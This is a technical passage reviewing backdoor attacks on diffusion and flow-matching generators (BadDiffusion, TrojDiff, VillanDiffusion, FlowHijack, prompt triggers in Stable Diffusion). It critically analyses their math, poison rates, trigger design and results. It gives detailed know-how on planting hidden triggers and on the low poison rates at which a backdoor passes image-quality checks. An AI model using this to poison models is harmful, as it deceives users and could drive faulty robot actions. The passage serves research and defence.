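and the denoiser should output about $\epsilon + 0.48\,r$. Suppose the target is black at this pixel ($y=-1$), the trigger is white ($r=1$) and the noise happens to be 0.5. The noisy value is then $-0.28 + 0.72 + 0.48 = 0.92$, and the correct output is $0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98$.

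The sampler subtracts about 1 per cent of this output from the current image and divides the result by 0.995. The trigger's share falls from 0.720 to 0.718, and the target's rises from 0.280 to 0.282. Repeating this down to step 1 brings the trigger's share to zero and the target's to one. A classifier turns a trigger into a wrong label in a single pass, whereas the denoiser has to get the correction about right a thousand times in a row. If it left the correction out and predicted only $\epsilon$, the division at every step would magnify the trigger more than 150-fold by the end.

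A clean picture can produce the same pixel value. If the original pixel was 0.5 and the noise was 0.81, the result is also $0.28 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 0.81 = 0.92$, but the correct output is now 0.81. The denoiser can't determine the correct output from this pixel alone.

### How one network learns both processes

The denoiser receives the noisy image and the step number, but no flag marking backdoored examples. The attacker trains it on clean and backdoored examples together. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* describes a single training loop that draws examples from both sets and applies the matching loss to each. *DisDet* (2024), a later study of detecting such attacks, also describes one model that learns to reverse both the clean and backdoored processes by optimising both objectives at the same time.

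Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the average of all the answers compatible with the input. For a denoiser trained on both processes, that average is

$$P(\text{clean}\mid x_t)\;\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t, \text{clean}] \;+\; P(\text{backdoored}\mid x_t)\;\mathbb{E}[\epsilon + \lambda_t r \mid x_t, \text{backdoored}]$$

The network can learn different outputs for clean and triggered inputs if the two are easy to distinguish, because the probability that a given input is triggered is then close to either 0 or 1. If they looked alike, the network would have to compromise between the two outputs, and both clean and triggered images would be worse.

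The denoiser can detect the trigger from the whole image, even though no single pixel is enough to reveal it. One trigger in the experiments is a grey square of 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 values in three colours. In pure starting noise, the average of those values has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{588}$, about 0.04. A trigger that raises each value by 0.5 moves the average by 12 standard deviations, so ordinary noise will practically never set off the backdoor by chance. The trigger fades later in generation, but by then the target is visible. At step 100 the target makes up 95 per cent of the picture, and the denoiser can detect it directly.

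BadDiffusion needs a larger trigger than a classifier attack because its trigger has to be detected against random noise. Gu and colleagues could use a single bright pixel in the corner of a digit image because that corner is always dark. In the noise that a diffusion model starts from, every value already varies with a standard deviation of 1, so if the trigger raised one value by 1, even the best detector would be wrong about 31 per cent of the time.

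Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, tested more generally whether denoisers pick up patterns in noise. They trained small models with noise from simple number generators whose successive values followed a rule. In one test they also replaced the pictures with random pixels, so that only the noise had a pattern. In this test, no denoiser can average a loss below 0.184 when the noise is independent. Models trained on patterned noise went below that limit, but their loss rose above it when the researchers switched to independent noise. Shuffling the same values into a random order removed most of the advantage. Deng and colleagues explain noise triggers in the same way, using the related attack TrojDiff as their example. They argue that the trigger becomes a cue for the target because training repeatedly pairs the two.

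In BadDiffusion, $r$ also contains the rest of the training picture, such as the face behind a pair of glasses. The denoiser therefore has to learn to remove an ordinary photograph as well as the trigger. It learns the trigger exactly but has to estimate the photograph from the noisy input.

### What happens at generation

Chou and colleagues leave the user's DDPM sampler unchanged. It produces an ordinary picture when it starts from noise with mean zero, $x_T \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, and the target image when it starts from the same noise with the trigger $g$ added, $x_T \sim \mathcal{N}(g, I)$. In the second case, the sampler removes the trigger and builds the target.

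Triggered noise differs slightly from the denoiser's training inputs, in which a photograph surrounded the trigger. At generation, normally only noise surrounds it. According to the conference slides, the backdoored model produces the target whether or not the input contains a face. The experiments also measured the attack on triggered noise without a photograph, so their results include any harm this mismatch does to the attack.

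The coefficient $\lambda_t$ comes from the DDPM update, so the correction is exact only for the DDPM sampler, and a user may choose a different one. Attacks on classifiers don't have this problem, because users don't choose between inference procedures when they run a classifier.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

The results date from 2022 and 2023 and come from small models that turn noise into images without a prompt. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Chou and colleagues took a DDPM that Google had already trained and fine-tuned all its layers for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. They used two triggers, the grey square and a stop sign of the same size, and five targets. Two targets repeated the trigger, either in its original position or shifted. The others were a simple pattern in the corner, a picture of a shoe and a picture of a hat. For each setting, they computed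 the FID from 10,000 images generated from ordinary noise and the MSE from images generated from triggered noise. They averaged the fine-tuning results over three runs.

The following table gives the results for three of the ten combinations. The row for 0 per cent is Google's original model.

| Poison rate | Grey square → hat: FID | MSE | Grey square → corner: FID | MSE | Stop sign → hat: FID | MSE |
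|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.106 | 14.83 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 9.92 | 0.053 | 8.32 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.0070 | 10.98 | 0.0026 | 7.57 | 0.0043 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 12.86 | 0.00015 | 8.17 | under 0.0005 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 20.10 | 0.00002 | 7.77 | 0.00001 |
| 90% | 19.09 | 0.00001 | 55.42 | under 0.00001 | 7.77 | under 0.00001 |

At 20 per cent, triggered noise produces an almost exact copy of the target in all ten combinations. Ordinary noise still produces good pictures, so a user checking their quality would find nothing wrong.

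#### Is a poison rate of 5 per cent enough?

Chou and colleagues conclude that a poison rate of 5 per cent is enough in most settings, but their results only weakly support this. With the grey square and the hat, the MSE at 5 per cent is still 0.158, about two thirds of the clean model's. Another of their tables gives 0.074 for the same setting, so results at this rate also seem to vary a good deal between runs.

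An average MSE can hide a mixture of good copies and complete failures. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, retested the successor method VillanDiffusion with the stop sign and the hat, and measured its success rate as well as its MSE. The attack succeeded 3 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 3 per cent, 38 per cent of the time at 5 per cent, and 96 per cent of the time at 10 per cent. The MSEs at the last two rates, 0.083 and 0.0043, are almost identical to those for BadDiffusion. Truong and Le were promoting a rival attack, but this close match suggests that they tested the older method fairly. With 50 epochs of fine-tuning, 10 per cent is a better estimate of the poisoning rate this attack needs on CIFAR-10.

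#### Effects on ordinary images

At poison rates up to 30 per cent, FID was no worse than that of Google's original model, and often much better. It stayed between about 7 and 9 at every poison rate with the stop sign trigger, but climbed steeply at high rates with the grey square, especially for simple targets, reaching 55 for the corner pattern at 90 per cent. Chou and colleagues suggest that simple triggers make training collapse more easily, and that colourful or complex targets help prevent this.

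The FID may have improved because these models had 50 more epochs of training than the original, not because of the backdoor. The right comparison is with a model fine-tuned for equally long on clean pictures. Chou and colleagues report an FID of about 28.59 for such a model and call it better than 14.83, although a lower FID is better. Either the number or the description must be wrong, so we can't tell from the paper whether fine-tuning with the backdoor reduces image quality compared with fine-tuning without it.

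#### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Chou and colleagues also trained models from random starting weights for 400 epochs, with the grey square as the trigger. These are single runs.

| Target and poison rate | Fine-tuned, 50 epochs: FID | MSE | From scratch, 400 epochs: FID | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 18.01 | 0.000003 |
| Hat, 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 19.53 | 0.000002 |
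| Corner, 5% | 9.92 | 0.053 | 18.06 | 0.00005 |
| Corner, 20% | 12.86 | 0.00015 | 21.97 | 0.00001 |

They describe fine-tuning as a more efficient attack than training from scratch, with a better FID and a comparable MSE. The FID is clearly better in every row, but the MSEs are far apart at a 5 per cent poison rate, where training from scratch gave a nearly perfect backdoor and fine-tuning mostly failed.

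Training length probably explains much of this. At a 5 per cent poison rate, each epoch contains 2,500 backdoored examples, which makes 125,000 over 50 epochs and a million over 400. The same calculation for other runs with the grey square and the hat gives:

| Training | Poison rate | Backdoored examples processed | MSE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 10 epochs | 20% | 100,000 | 0.084 | 18.10 |
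| Fine-tuned, 50 epochs | 5% | 125,000 | 0.158 | 8.53 |
| Fine-tuned, 20 epochs | 20% | 200,000 | 0.0071 | 16.11 |
| Fine-tuned, 50 epochs | 10% | 250,000 | 0.0070 | 8.81 |
| Fine-tuned, 10 epochs | 50% | 250,000 | 0.0007 | 18.93 |
| Fine-tuned, 50 epochs | 20% | 500,000 | 0.00001 | 8.89 |
| From scratch, 400 epochs | 5% | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 18.01 |

The MSE falls roughly in line with the rise in the total number of backdoored examples processed. The BadDiffusion attacker runs the training and can make up for a low poison rate by training for longer, so the poison rate matters less than it does when an attacker can only slip images into someone else's dataset.

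Chou and colleagues also report that 10 epochs at a 20 per cent poison rate are enough to produce the hat, but the average MSE of 0.084 means the model can't have done so reliably. Short fine-tuning also left the FID above that of the original model. The full 50 epochs took only about two hours when Truong and Le injected a backdoor into a CIFAR-10 model.

#### Trigger size

Chou and colleagues resized both triggers. The poison rate was apparently 5 per cent, since the results for the standard size match the runs at that rate. With the hat as the target, enlarging the grey square from 14 to 18 pixels a side cut the MSE from 0.160 to 0.013. Shrinking it to 4 pixels raised the MSE to 0.233, just below the clean model's 0.241. This fits the averaging argument, since a larger square changes more values and stands out more from the noise.

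The stop sign showed no such steady trend. With the shoe as the target, it worked best at 8 pixels, with an MSE of 0.043, compared with 0.168 at the standard 14. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how quickly a model learns a trigger, and at this low poison rate some of the variation may be chance.

### Faces and damaged pictures

To test at higher resolution, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned another Google model for 100 epochs on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, at 256 by 256 pixels. They used two triggers: a pair of glasses, with a picture of a cat as the target, and a grey square, with the hat as the target. They ran each setting once.

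| Poison rate | Glasses → cat: FID | MSE | Grey square → hat: FID | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.43 | 0.385 | 8.43 | 0.252 |
| 20% | 7.43 | 0.0033 | 7.38 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 7.25 | 0.0003 | 7.36 | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 7.51 | 0.00002 | 7.51 | 0.00007 |

They conclude that a poison rate of 20 per cent is enough, which is true for the glasses and the cat. With the grey square, the model still fell well short of producing the hat at that rate and needed 30 per cent. Neither pair worsened the FID score for ordinary images, even when half the training set was backdoored.

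The backdoor also worked when the model repaired damaged pictures, a task called inpainting when parts are missing. Chou and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model with the stop sign as the trigger, the corner pattern as the target and a poison rate of 10 per cent. They damaged 2,048 pictures by adding noise or by cutting out lines or a box, and had the model restore them in 400 steps. They judged the repairs with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person. The model could still repair pictures without the trigger, but it produced the target when a picture contained the stop sign. Here the trigger is in the picture given to the model, as it is with a classifier, so setting off the backdoor doesn't require control of the random starting noise.

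## Does the construction carry over to other targets, noise schedules and samplers?

BadDiffusion makes a model reproduce one fixed picture, and its correction term is exact only for the DDPM sampler. The TrojDiff attack can make a model produce a whole class of pictures, but the attacker must run a special sampler to trigger the backdoor. VillanDiffusion works with the user's existing sampler by adapting the correction term to it.

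### Replacing the noise

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, kept the ordinary forward process and changed the noise. Wherever the process has $\epsilon$, they put $\gamma\epsilon + \mu$, with $\mu = (1-\gamma)\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the trigger image, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the noise stays random. If $y$ is the target picture, a backdoored example at step $t$ is

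$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;(\gamma\epsilon + \mu)$$

By the last step the target has almost vanished, leaving $\gamma\epsilon + \mu$. BadDiffusion trains on noise mixed with a stamped photograph, but here the training inputs contain only the trigger and noise, like the inputs at generation.

To get this mixture from a step-by-step process, each step has to add a little of the trigger:

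$$x'_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\;x'_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\gamma\epsilon_t + k_t\,\mu$$

By the first formula, the trigger's share is $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ after step $t-1$ and must be $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ after step $t$. The step shrinks what is already there by the factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and $k_t$ has to make up the difference:

$$k_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

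On the standard schedule, step 500 adds about 0.5% of $\mu$. Chen and colleagues state the condition as a sum over all earlier steps and compute the values in order from $k_1$. This formula is an analytic solution to that condition, though they write that they could not find one.

### An ordinary loss and a special sampler

The loss for a backdoored example is $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t)\rVert^2$, the same as for a clean one. The denoiser only has to predict the random part of the noise, so its output needs no correction term. The sampler removes the trigger instead, by solving the mixing formula for the target:

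$$\hat y = \frac{x'_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;(\gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t) + \mu)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This calculation requires $\mu$ and $\gamma$. The triggered sampler uses both at every step and also multiplies its fresh noise by $\gamma$. An ordinary sampler has neither. If it started from triggered noise, it would not remove $\mu$, and the division at each step would magnify $\mu$, as in BadDiffusion without the correction.

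In the scenario Chen and colleagues describe, the user generates pictures with the ordinary sampler, while the attacker can activate the backdoor with a different one. The attacker must therefore control the sampling code as well as the starting noise, whereas activating a backdoor in a classifier only requires putting the trigger in the input.

The attack works about equally well with different amounts of sampling randomness. DDIM has a setting, $\eta$, that scales the noise added during sampling from none at 0 to the DDPM amount at 1. Chen and colleagues tried values across this range, and the success rate stayed close to 87 per cent. It also changed little when they varied the number of sampling steps from 10 to 1,000.

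### A class, a foreign class or one picture

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of target. The first was a class in the training data. For CIFAR-10 this was horses, and for the celebrity portraits of CelebA it was smiling faces with heavy makeup and slightly open mouths. The second was a class outside the training data, handwritten eights from MNIST. The third was a single picture of Mickey Mouse.

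They fine-tuned existing models for 100,000 steps with one of two triggers. One was a Hello Kitty picture blended into the noise with $\gamma = 0.6$. The other was a white patch in the corner, with $\gamma$ set to 0.1 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere. For the class targets, a classifier checked whether each of 10,000 pictures generated with the trigger showed the target class.

| Target and measure | Trigger | CIFAR-10, DDPM | CIFAR-10, DDIM | CelebA, DDPM | CelebA, DDIM |
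|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class in the data, success | Hello Kitty | 90.1% | 87.3% | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| Class in the data, success | Patch | 79.3% | 81.5% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Handwritten eights, success | Hello Kitty | 99.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Handwritten eights, success | Patch | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Mickey Mouse, MSE | Hello Kitty | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Mickey Mouse, MSE | Patch | 0.000015 | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |

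The success rate for the eights is over 98 per cent on CelebA. Chen and colleagues claim the same for CIFAR-10, but one result there is 97.6 per cent.

The rates for the different targets are hard to compare because they depend on classifiers that differ in accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier recognised only 90.0 per cent of real test pictures of horses, so the attack's 90.1 per cent is about as good as a perfect attack would score. The CelebA classifier recognised 89.6 per cent of real test faces from the target class but 96.9 per cent of generated ones, probably because the generated faces resembled typical training examples more closely than the real test faces did. Chen and colleagues also interpret the result this way.

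A picture can also count as a success without being a good example of its class. Chen and colleagues measured this with "attack precision", the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real target pictures. Real eights from the test set scored 77 per cent. Eights from the backdoored CIFAR-10 model scored about 75 per cent with DDPM, but only 65 per cent with DDIM.

#### What the backdoor costs in image quality

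To measure the effect on ordinary images, the study uses a control model fine-tuned for the same length of time on clean data. Clean fine-tuning alone raised the CIFAR-10 model's FID from 3.18 to 4.60 with DDPM sampling. The backdoored models scored between 4.59 and 4.81, so the backdoor added at most 0.21. With DDIM it added up to 0.73, and on CelebA the backdoored models sometimes scored better than the control. Chen and colleagues attribute the initial rise to their training code. A model trained with it from scratch ended at an FID of 5.23, and long fine-tuning moved the unusually good pre-trained model towards that level.

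#### How much of the training is backdoored

If the target class is already in the data, the attacker needs no additional pictures. Each horse in a batch is used once as a clean example and once as a backdoored one, so about 9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training examples are backdoored. For the eights, the share is a third. For Mickey Mouse, the paper describes the batch of target pictures as "10% smaller" than the clean batch, which would make the share 47 per cent. The phrase probably means a tenth of the size, which would make it 9 per cent, since the paper says that a single picture is easier to learn than a class.

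As with BadDiffusion, the attack's success depends on the length of training. With the horse target and DDIM sampling, its success rate was zero after 20,000 steps and 85.9 per cent after 50,000, and it levelled off at around 100,000 steps.

#### How strong the trigger should be

The blended trigger worked best at a moderate strength. At $\gamma = 0.3$, where the trigger dominates the noise, parts of the trigger remained visible in the generated pictures. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the success rate for horses fell to 83.4 per cent with DDPM and 79.1 per cent with DDIM.

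Chen and colleagues attribute this fall to overlap between ordinary and triggered noise, but the two barely overlap at the last step. The average squared value over a CIFAR-10 image is close to 1 for ordinary noise, with a standard deviation of 0.026, and around 0.82 or less for triggered noise. That is a gap of about seven standard deviations, before counting the Hello Kitty pattern. The noise therefore contains enough information to distinguish the two, though the difference may be hard for the network to learn.

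A patch with no randomness ($\gamma = 0$) also weakened the attack. On CIFAR-10 with DDPM, the precision of the eights fell from 75.3 to 40.1 per cent, and the MSE for Mickey Mouse rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024. A grey square often remained in the corner. Chen and colleagues argue that the model cannot turn fixed pixels into varied outputs. The loss also trains the denoiser to predict noise that has left no trace in those pixels.

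### A general formula for the forward process

VillanDiffusion extends the BadDiffusion approach to other noise schedules. Chou and colleagues write the backdoored forward process with three coefficients, one each for the target, the stamped picture and the noise:

$$x'_t = \hat\alpha(t)\;y + \hat\rho(t)\;r + \hat\beta(t)\;\epsilon$$

The clean process uses the same $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ but has no term in $r$. The backdoored process must start as the target alone and end as $r$ plus noise. BadDiffusion is the case in which the coefficients of the target, $r$ and the noise are $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, respectively.

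In the score-based models that Chou and colleagues tested, $\hat\alpha$ stays constant, so the image's pixel values are never scaled down, and the noise grows until it hides the image. Their formula does not cover TrojDiff, which also reduces the noise in triggered examples, but Truong and Le later wrote a single-step formula that does.

From the three coefficients, Chou and colleagues calculate what the denoiser has to output, which they call the backdoor score function:

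$$-\hat\beta(t)\,\nabla_{x'_t}\log q(x'_t) \;-\; \frac{2H(t)}{(1+\zeta)\,G^2(t)}\;r$$

The first part is the ordinary noise prediction, written as a score, and the second is the correction term. $H(t)$ is the amount of $r$ that one reverse step must add, which is negative because the step removes $r$. $G^2(t)$ is the weight on the denoiser's prediction in a sampler that adds fresh noise. The number $\zeta$ is 1 for such a sampler and 0 for a deterministic one. With BadDiffusion's coefficients, the correction equals BadDiffusion's $\lambda_t r$ when $\zeta = 1$ and twice that when $\zeta = 0$.

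### Why deterministic samplers need twice the correction

Random and deterministic samplers can produce the same distribution of noisy images at every noise level. The random sampler adds noise at each step, so it must remove more to reach the same noise level. When the steps are small, it subtracts twice as much of the denoiser's prediction as the deterministic sampler does.

At step 500 of the standard schedule, DDPM subtracts 1.05 per cent of the prediction and DDIM 0.52 per cent, and both then divide by 0.995. Both must also remove the same amount of the stamped picture, about 0.005 $r$. With DDPM, a correction of 0.48 $r$ in the prediction is enough. DDIM uses only half as much of the prediction, so the correction has to be 0.96 $r$. In general, the deterministic correction is

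$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;r \;\approx\; \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;r$$

or roughly the noise level times $r$, where BadDiffusion has half the noise level.

For the pixel in the earlier example, with $r = 1$ and noise of 0.5, the correct output at step 500 is $0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98$ for DDPM and $0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46$ for DDIM. If a user runs a BadDiffusion model with DDIM and the denoiser outputs 0.98, the sampler removes only half as much of the trigger as it should. After the division, the trigger's share rises from 0.720 to 0.721 instead of falling to 0.718. The same error recurs at every step, so the trigger never fades and the target never appears.

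#### Checking this against the experiments

In their main text, Chou and colleagues write that BadDiffusion performs badly with DDIM at $\eta = 1$ and well at $\eta = 0$. This is the wrong way round, as both their theory and the results in their appendix show. The following table gives these results for the stop sign trigger and the hat target at a poison rate of 20 per cent. The second column gives the correction that the sampler would need at step 500, calculated for small steps as $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/(1+\eta^2)$. BadDiffusion trains the model for a correction of 0.48, and this version of VillanDiffusion trains it for 0.96.

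| Randomness $\eta$ | Correction needed | BadDiffusion: MSE | VillanDiffusion ($\zeta=0$): MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.236 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.237 | 0.0026 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.019 | 0.146 |

A clean model's MSE is 0.241, so BadDiffusion fails almost completely at every setting except 1. It also fails with other deterministic samplers, even at a poison rate of 50 per cent.

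VillanDiffusion has the opposite weakness, because a model trained for deterministic samplers largely loses its backdoor from $\eta = 0.6$ upwards. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a study of detecting and removing backdoors, nevertheless describes VillanDiffusion's backdoors as stable across samplers. A user who chose a more random sampler would disable the backdoor without knowing, but image quality would also fall. The FID of the model's ordinary images rose from 10.5 to 18.2 between $\eta = 0$ and $\eta = 1$.

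### Results on different models

For their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Google's DDPM for 100 epochs with the deterministic correction. They generated images with several fast samplers, which solve the reverse process as a differential equation in relatively few steps.

The CIFAR-10 tests probably cover about three distinct samplers rather than the ten listed. When the trigger is the stop sign and the target is a shifted copy of it, six sampler configurations have identical FIDs and MSEs at every poison rate, and three others also match one another exactly. Different solvers are unlikely to agree to three significant figures, and several of these solvers gave clearly different results in the latent diffusion experiments.

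All of those samplers produced the target reliably at a poison rate of 20 per cent, with an MSE of at most 0.00016 for the stop sign and the hat. Chou and colleagues consider 10 per cent sufficient, but at that rate DDIM had an average MSE of 0.031, about an eighth of the clean model's. If failed attempts look like a clean model's output, roughly one attempt in eight failed.

Ordinary images stayed good with the stop sign, as they had with BadDiffusion. With the grey square, quality again fell at high poison rates. For one target, the FID with the fast solver UniPC reached 31 at a 90 per cent poison rate. The comparison is again with Google's original model rather than a control like Chen and colleagues'.

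The next table compares the different kinds of model. The latent diffusion model and the DDPM use UniPC. The score-based model uses its own sampler, which adds randomness.

| Model and dataset | Trigger → target | Poison rate | MSE, clean → backdoored | FID, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Stop sign → hat | 20% | 0.241 → 0.0001 | 11.2 → 9.0 |
| DDPM, CelebA-HQ | Glasses → cat | 20% | 0.385 → 0.0033 | 13.9 → 20.7 |
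| DDPM, CelebA-HQ | Stop sign → hat | 30% | 0.252 → 0.0012 | 13.9 → 27.7 |
| Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | Glasses → cat | 70% | 0.384 → 0.372 | 23.4 → 24.0 |
| Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | Glasses → cat | 90% | 0.384 → 0.0003 | 23.4 → 23.0 |
| Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | Stop sign → hat | 50% | 0.251 → 0.251 | 23.4 → 23.2 |
| Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | Stop sign → hat | 70% | 0.251 → 0.0011 | 23.4 → 24.2 |
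| Score-based, CIFAR-10 | Stop sign → hat | 30% | not reported → 0.109 | 10.9 → 12.8 |

#### Larger portraits

On CelebA-HQ, the backdoor worked with some samplers but not others. With the stop sign at 20 per cent, UniPC failed to produce the hat (MSE 0.244), while second-order DPM-Solver succeeded (MSE 0.0012). Third-order DPM-Solver still had an MSE of 0.166 at 50 per cent. These were single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

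The attack also damaged ordinary portraits, raising the FID from 13.9 to 20.7 or more. A user who compared the FID with the advertised score would probably notice the difference. BadDiffusion caused no such damage on the same dataset. Chou and colleagues expect longer training to help, but they had already trained for 1,500 epochs.

#### Latent diffusion

Latent diffusion matters most in practice, because Stable Diffusion uses it. Here the backdoor started working abruptly as the poison rate rose. With the glasses trigger, three poison rates from 30 to 70 per cent had almost no effect, but at 90 per cent the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the target cat. With the stop sign trigger, the backdoor started working between 50 and 70 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, the FID for the glasses and the cat rose by no more than about 7 per cent with any of the four samplers, so a quality check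 would not expose the backdoor.

Chou and colleagues don't explain why the required rates are so high. The attack remains possible for an attacker who runs the training, because they can use any rate. But these rates are far above the 10 per cent that was enough for Gu and colleagues' digit classifier, and nobody could reach them by secretly adding pictures to someone else's dataset.

#### Score-based models

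For the score-based model, Chou and colleagues added training examples that showed the trigger without a photograph around it, so that the model would also learn to respond to the trigger alone. They report a success rate of 70 per cent when the added examples equalled 70 per cent of the dataset's size. The MSE stayed near 0.1 at every poison rate. It fell only to about 0.10 even when they added seven times as many examples as the dataset contained, and the FID rose to between 17 and 18. The formula covers this schedule, but the backdoor was much less reliable in these experiments than on DDPM.

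#### Repairing damaged pictures

VillanDiffusion also worked with fast samplers when the model was repairing damaged images. Chou and colleagues used 50 steps to restore 1,024 damaged CIFAR-10 images, with the stop sign as the trigger and a poison rate of 20 per cent. With UniPC, the MSE for the hat target was 0.002 for images blurred with noise or missing lines, and 0.022 for images missing a box. The model also reproduced the shoe target less exactly when a box was missing.

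### Flow matching and diffusion transformers

Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX differ from the models in these experiments in two ways. They use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, in place of the older convolutional denoiser. They also use flow matching, which replaces the noise schedule with a path from noise to picture. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) describes the most popular version, in which the path is a straight line:

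$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

Here $x_0$ is noise, $x_1$ is a training picture, and $t$ runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the picture, the reverse of DDPM. The network learns to predict the velocity along the path, $x_1 - x_0$, and a sampler turns noise into a picture by solving the differential equation given by that velocity.

The mathematics of BadDiffusion does not depend on the type of network. Moving the origin also makes sense for a straight path, where it would shift the velocity by a constant amount. Straight-path models normally use deterministic sampling, so a mismatch between random and deterministic samplers would be less likely. But this argument rests only on the formulas. Latent diffusion needed high poison rates, so a backdoor may work less well in practice than the formulas suggest.

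The clearest experimental evidence on flow matching comes from robots. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take camera images and an instruction and generate a short sequence of movements from noise. The trigger was something in the scene, such as an upside-down cup, an open drawer or a potted plant in the background. As with ControlNet's guiding images, the trigger reaches the network without added noise.

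An and colleagues' attacker fine-tunes the model with an altered loss. When the trigger is present, the loss trains the network to follow the velocity towards a harmful action, such as a fixed pose or a movement that slightly misses its object. It does this only for $t$ between 0 and 0.4, the noisier part of the path. They argue that the solver amplifies this early error over the rest of the path. Another term in the loss keeps the triggered movement close to normal speed, which makes the movement harder to notice. They report high success rates with little loss of normal performance, and demonstrated the attack on a real robot arm.

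A backdoor has to be learned over a range of noise levels. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that FlowHijack's success collapses when the altered early part of the path shrinks towards pure noise, because the network then gets too little training signal to learn the harmful velocity. By contrast, DRIFT's own attack adds a visible patch to the camera image and leaves the model unchanged. It works best when the attacker designs the patch to disrupt only the first step.

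Recent work on image generators concentrates on prompts. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) plants backdoors in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, which has three, and describes such multi-encoder models as "largely unexplored" in backdoor research. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests a defence on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, against five attacks that all use words or characters as triggers. These studies show that attackers can target the newer models through their conditions. Neither tests a trigger in the starting noise, so they leave open whether the BadDiffusion construction works on a flow-matching image generator, and at what poison rate.

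## How can words in a prompt act as the trigger?

An attacker can teach the model to associate certain words with a certain image, which is close to what Gu and colleagues did with classifiers. The attacker doesn't have to change the forward process, because a trigger in the prompt is never part of the image and the sampler doesn't have to remove it. A trigger in the starting noise does require that change, because the sampler must remove the trigger while it builds the image.

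### An ordinary loss on a false pair

The VillanDiffusion framework covers captions as well as noise. Let $x$ be a training picture, $y$ the target picture, $c$ the encoded caption of $x$, and $c'$ the encoding of the same caption with the trigger added. Chou and colleagues train the denoiser on the sum of two terms:

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2 \;+\; \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t, c')\rVert^2$$

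Here $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two pictures after ordinary noising. Each term is the usual loss of a text-to-image model, with $\epsilon$ as the correct answer. Chou and colleagues also give a loss for hiding an image trigger in the starting noise of a text-to-image model, and that loss again includes the stamped picture and its correction term. The altered forward process is therefore specific to triggers in the noise, even in a model that takes a prompt.

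BadDiffusion fails with DDIM because a deterministic sampler needs twice the correction, so the choice of sampler should matter much less for an attack with no correction term.

Ordinary training would compute the same second term if someone had added the triggered caption and the target picture to the dataset as a pair. The caption contains the trigger and the picture is the false answer, whereas in a poisoned classifier the trigger is in the picture and the false answer is the label. A poisoner can supply both the caption and the picture as files, which isn't possible for the false answer to a noise trigger.

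In principle, then, an attacker who uses a prompt trigger needs to control only the training data. Most researchers who developed these attacks nevertheless assumed that the attacker controlled the training process or the finished model, and used that control to protect image quality or to save data and time.

### Triggers that the model cannot tell apart

Chou and colleagues tested the caption loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten triggers, including the made-up word "mignneko", the ordinary word "anonymous" and some emojis. They fine-tuned the model on captioned celebrity portraits and, separately, on 833 captioned Pokémon pictures, with one fixed picture as the target in each case. They kept the text encoder frozen. The loss used each caption twice, once with its own picture and once with the trigger added and the target picture, so half of the training signal was poisoned.

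Each trigger's "caption similarity" was measured as the cosine similarity between a caption's encodings with and without the trigger. A value near 1 means that the trigger barely changes the encoding. As the similarity rose, the model responded more similarly to clean and triggered captions, until it was about equally likely to produce the target for either. "Mignneko" had a low similarity and worked well in both datasets. "Anonymous" had a low similarity with the portrait captions and a high one with the Pokémon captions, and it worked well only on the portraits.

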